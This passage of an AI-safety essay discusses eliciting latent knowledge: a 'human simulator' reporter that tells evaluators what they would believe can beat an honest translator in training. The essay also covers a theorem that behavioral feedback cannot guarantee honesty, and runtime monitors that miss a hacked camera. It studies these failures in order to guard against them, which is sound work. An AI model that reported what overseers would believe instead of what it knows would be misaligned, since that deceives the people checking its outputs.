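- The direct translator finds the model's own representation of the diamond and reports what it implies.
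- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

If all the labels are correct, both reporters have zero loss, so training does not favor the translator. If annotators were fooled in ten of 10,000 clips, the translator is penalized for answering correctly on those ten, while the simulator matches the labels, so training favors the simulator.

This problem differs from that of a mixed fiber, where safe and unsafe cases share a latent state, so no detector can tell them apart. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds with identical predicted video, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which it has been stolen and the camera hacked. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both worlds, but the translator can give different answers if the model's internal states differ.

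Christiano and colleagues consider many remedies and look for a case that defeats each one. One remedy is to have a person secretly tamper with the camera and label the result, since that person knows what happened. The human simulator can still fit these labels by imitating a more careful observer, who checks for every trick a person could invent, but it would miss tricks that no person could understand. Another remedy is to penalize complicated reporters, because simulating a person seems harder than looking up a fact. But if the model represents the world very differently from people, for example as atoms instead of objects, translating its representation into human terms may be more complicated than simulating a person.

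Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy that gives feedback only on an agent's behavior is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is always correct during training. An honest agent and one that predicts the evaluator's judgment can behave identically throughout training and differ afterward, for example when a weather station's wind gauge jams at "no wind". The honest agent, if it has inferred the fault, will answer from the other instruments, while the other agent will report no wind if the evaluator would believe the gauge. The theorem doesn't show that dishonest agents are likely, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine an agent's internal workings.

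For robots, the most practical response is to label the data with a better instrument than the one the detector will use. Kim and colleagues, for instance, used an infrared camera to label hazards that the color images didn't show. A detector that learned only how the wax looks to a person would have fit those labels badly. This approach works as long as such an instrument exists and nothing the planner does can make the instrument's readings wrong.

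### Does harm reduce to checkable predicates?

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about edge cases. They discuss several ways to write a specification, such as learning it from data, defining harm formally by hand, or requiring conservative conditions that are sufficient for safety but not necessary. A defender in an online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* grants that defining harm is difficult but suggests that detecting it may be easy once a definition and a world model exist. A commenter on Ammann's reply to critics asks how anyone would specify that an AI system must not exploit human psychology, and the limits Ammann places on the proposal suggest that nobody can do this yet.

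Christiano and colleagues avoid defining the predicate by asking only questions with clear answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room. People would then judge whether the answers describe an acceptable outcome. Wentworth doesn't require a written definition either, only proof that the model's variable matches the concept people already have.

For physical hazards, engineers can test how well the reduction works. They can inspect the wax after each run and count the burnt batches that the brightness rule missed. If 300 independent runs produce no such batch, the $3/n$ rule limits the second term of the harm bound to about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence, as long as the planner and the conditions stay the same. Engineers can also use AI systems, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, to find cases in which two candidate definitions disagree. For example, "mean brightness above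 0.75" and "any pixel above 0.75" disagree about the unevenly heated pan, and a person could decide which to use. Neither method works for a harm that people can't recognize when they see the outcome.

### Do labels hold where no labeler has looked?

Wentworth and the Alignment Research Center both refuse to assume that a detector trained on familiar situations will extrapolate correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues take it as certain that conditions will change. They all disagree about what to do next.

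Ammann and Delgrange both propose checks for when the world model may be unreliable. Ammann's runtime monitor compares observations with predictions and switches to a backup controller when they disagree, and Delgrange's verifier withholds approval where data are scarce. These checks would catch many unfamiliar situations, but not the stolen diamond. The world model predicted that the camera would show a diamond, and it does, so the monitor detects no discrepancy. Only a correct reading of the model's internal state, or a sensor the thief hasn't fooled, would reveal the theft.

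Sometimes the human concept itself no longer fits the world. Wentworth gives the example of cars and trucks, which form two clear groups until manufacturers build every kind of vehicle in between. No amount of labeling would then show which new vehicles are "really" trucks. Wentworth expects that a system could at least detect that the old pattern no longer fits and alert a person. That person would have to decide what the word should now mean, and any proof that used the old predicate would have to be redone.
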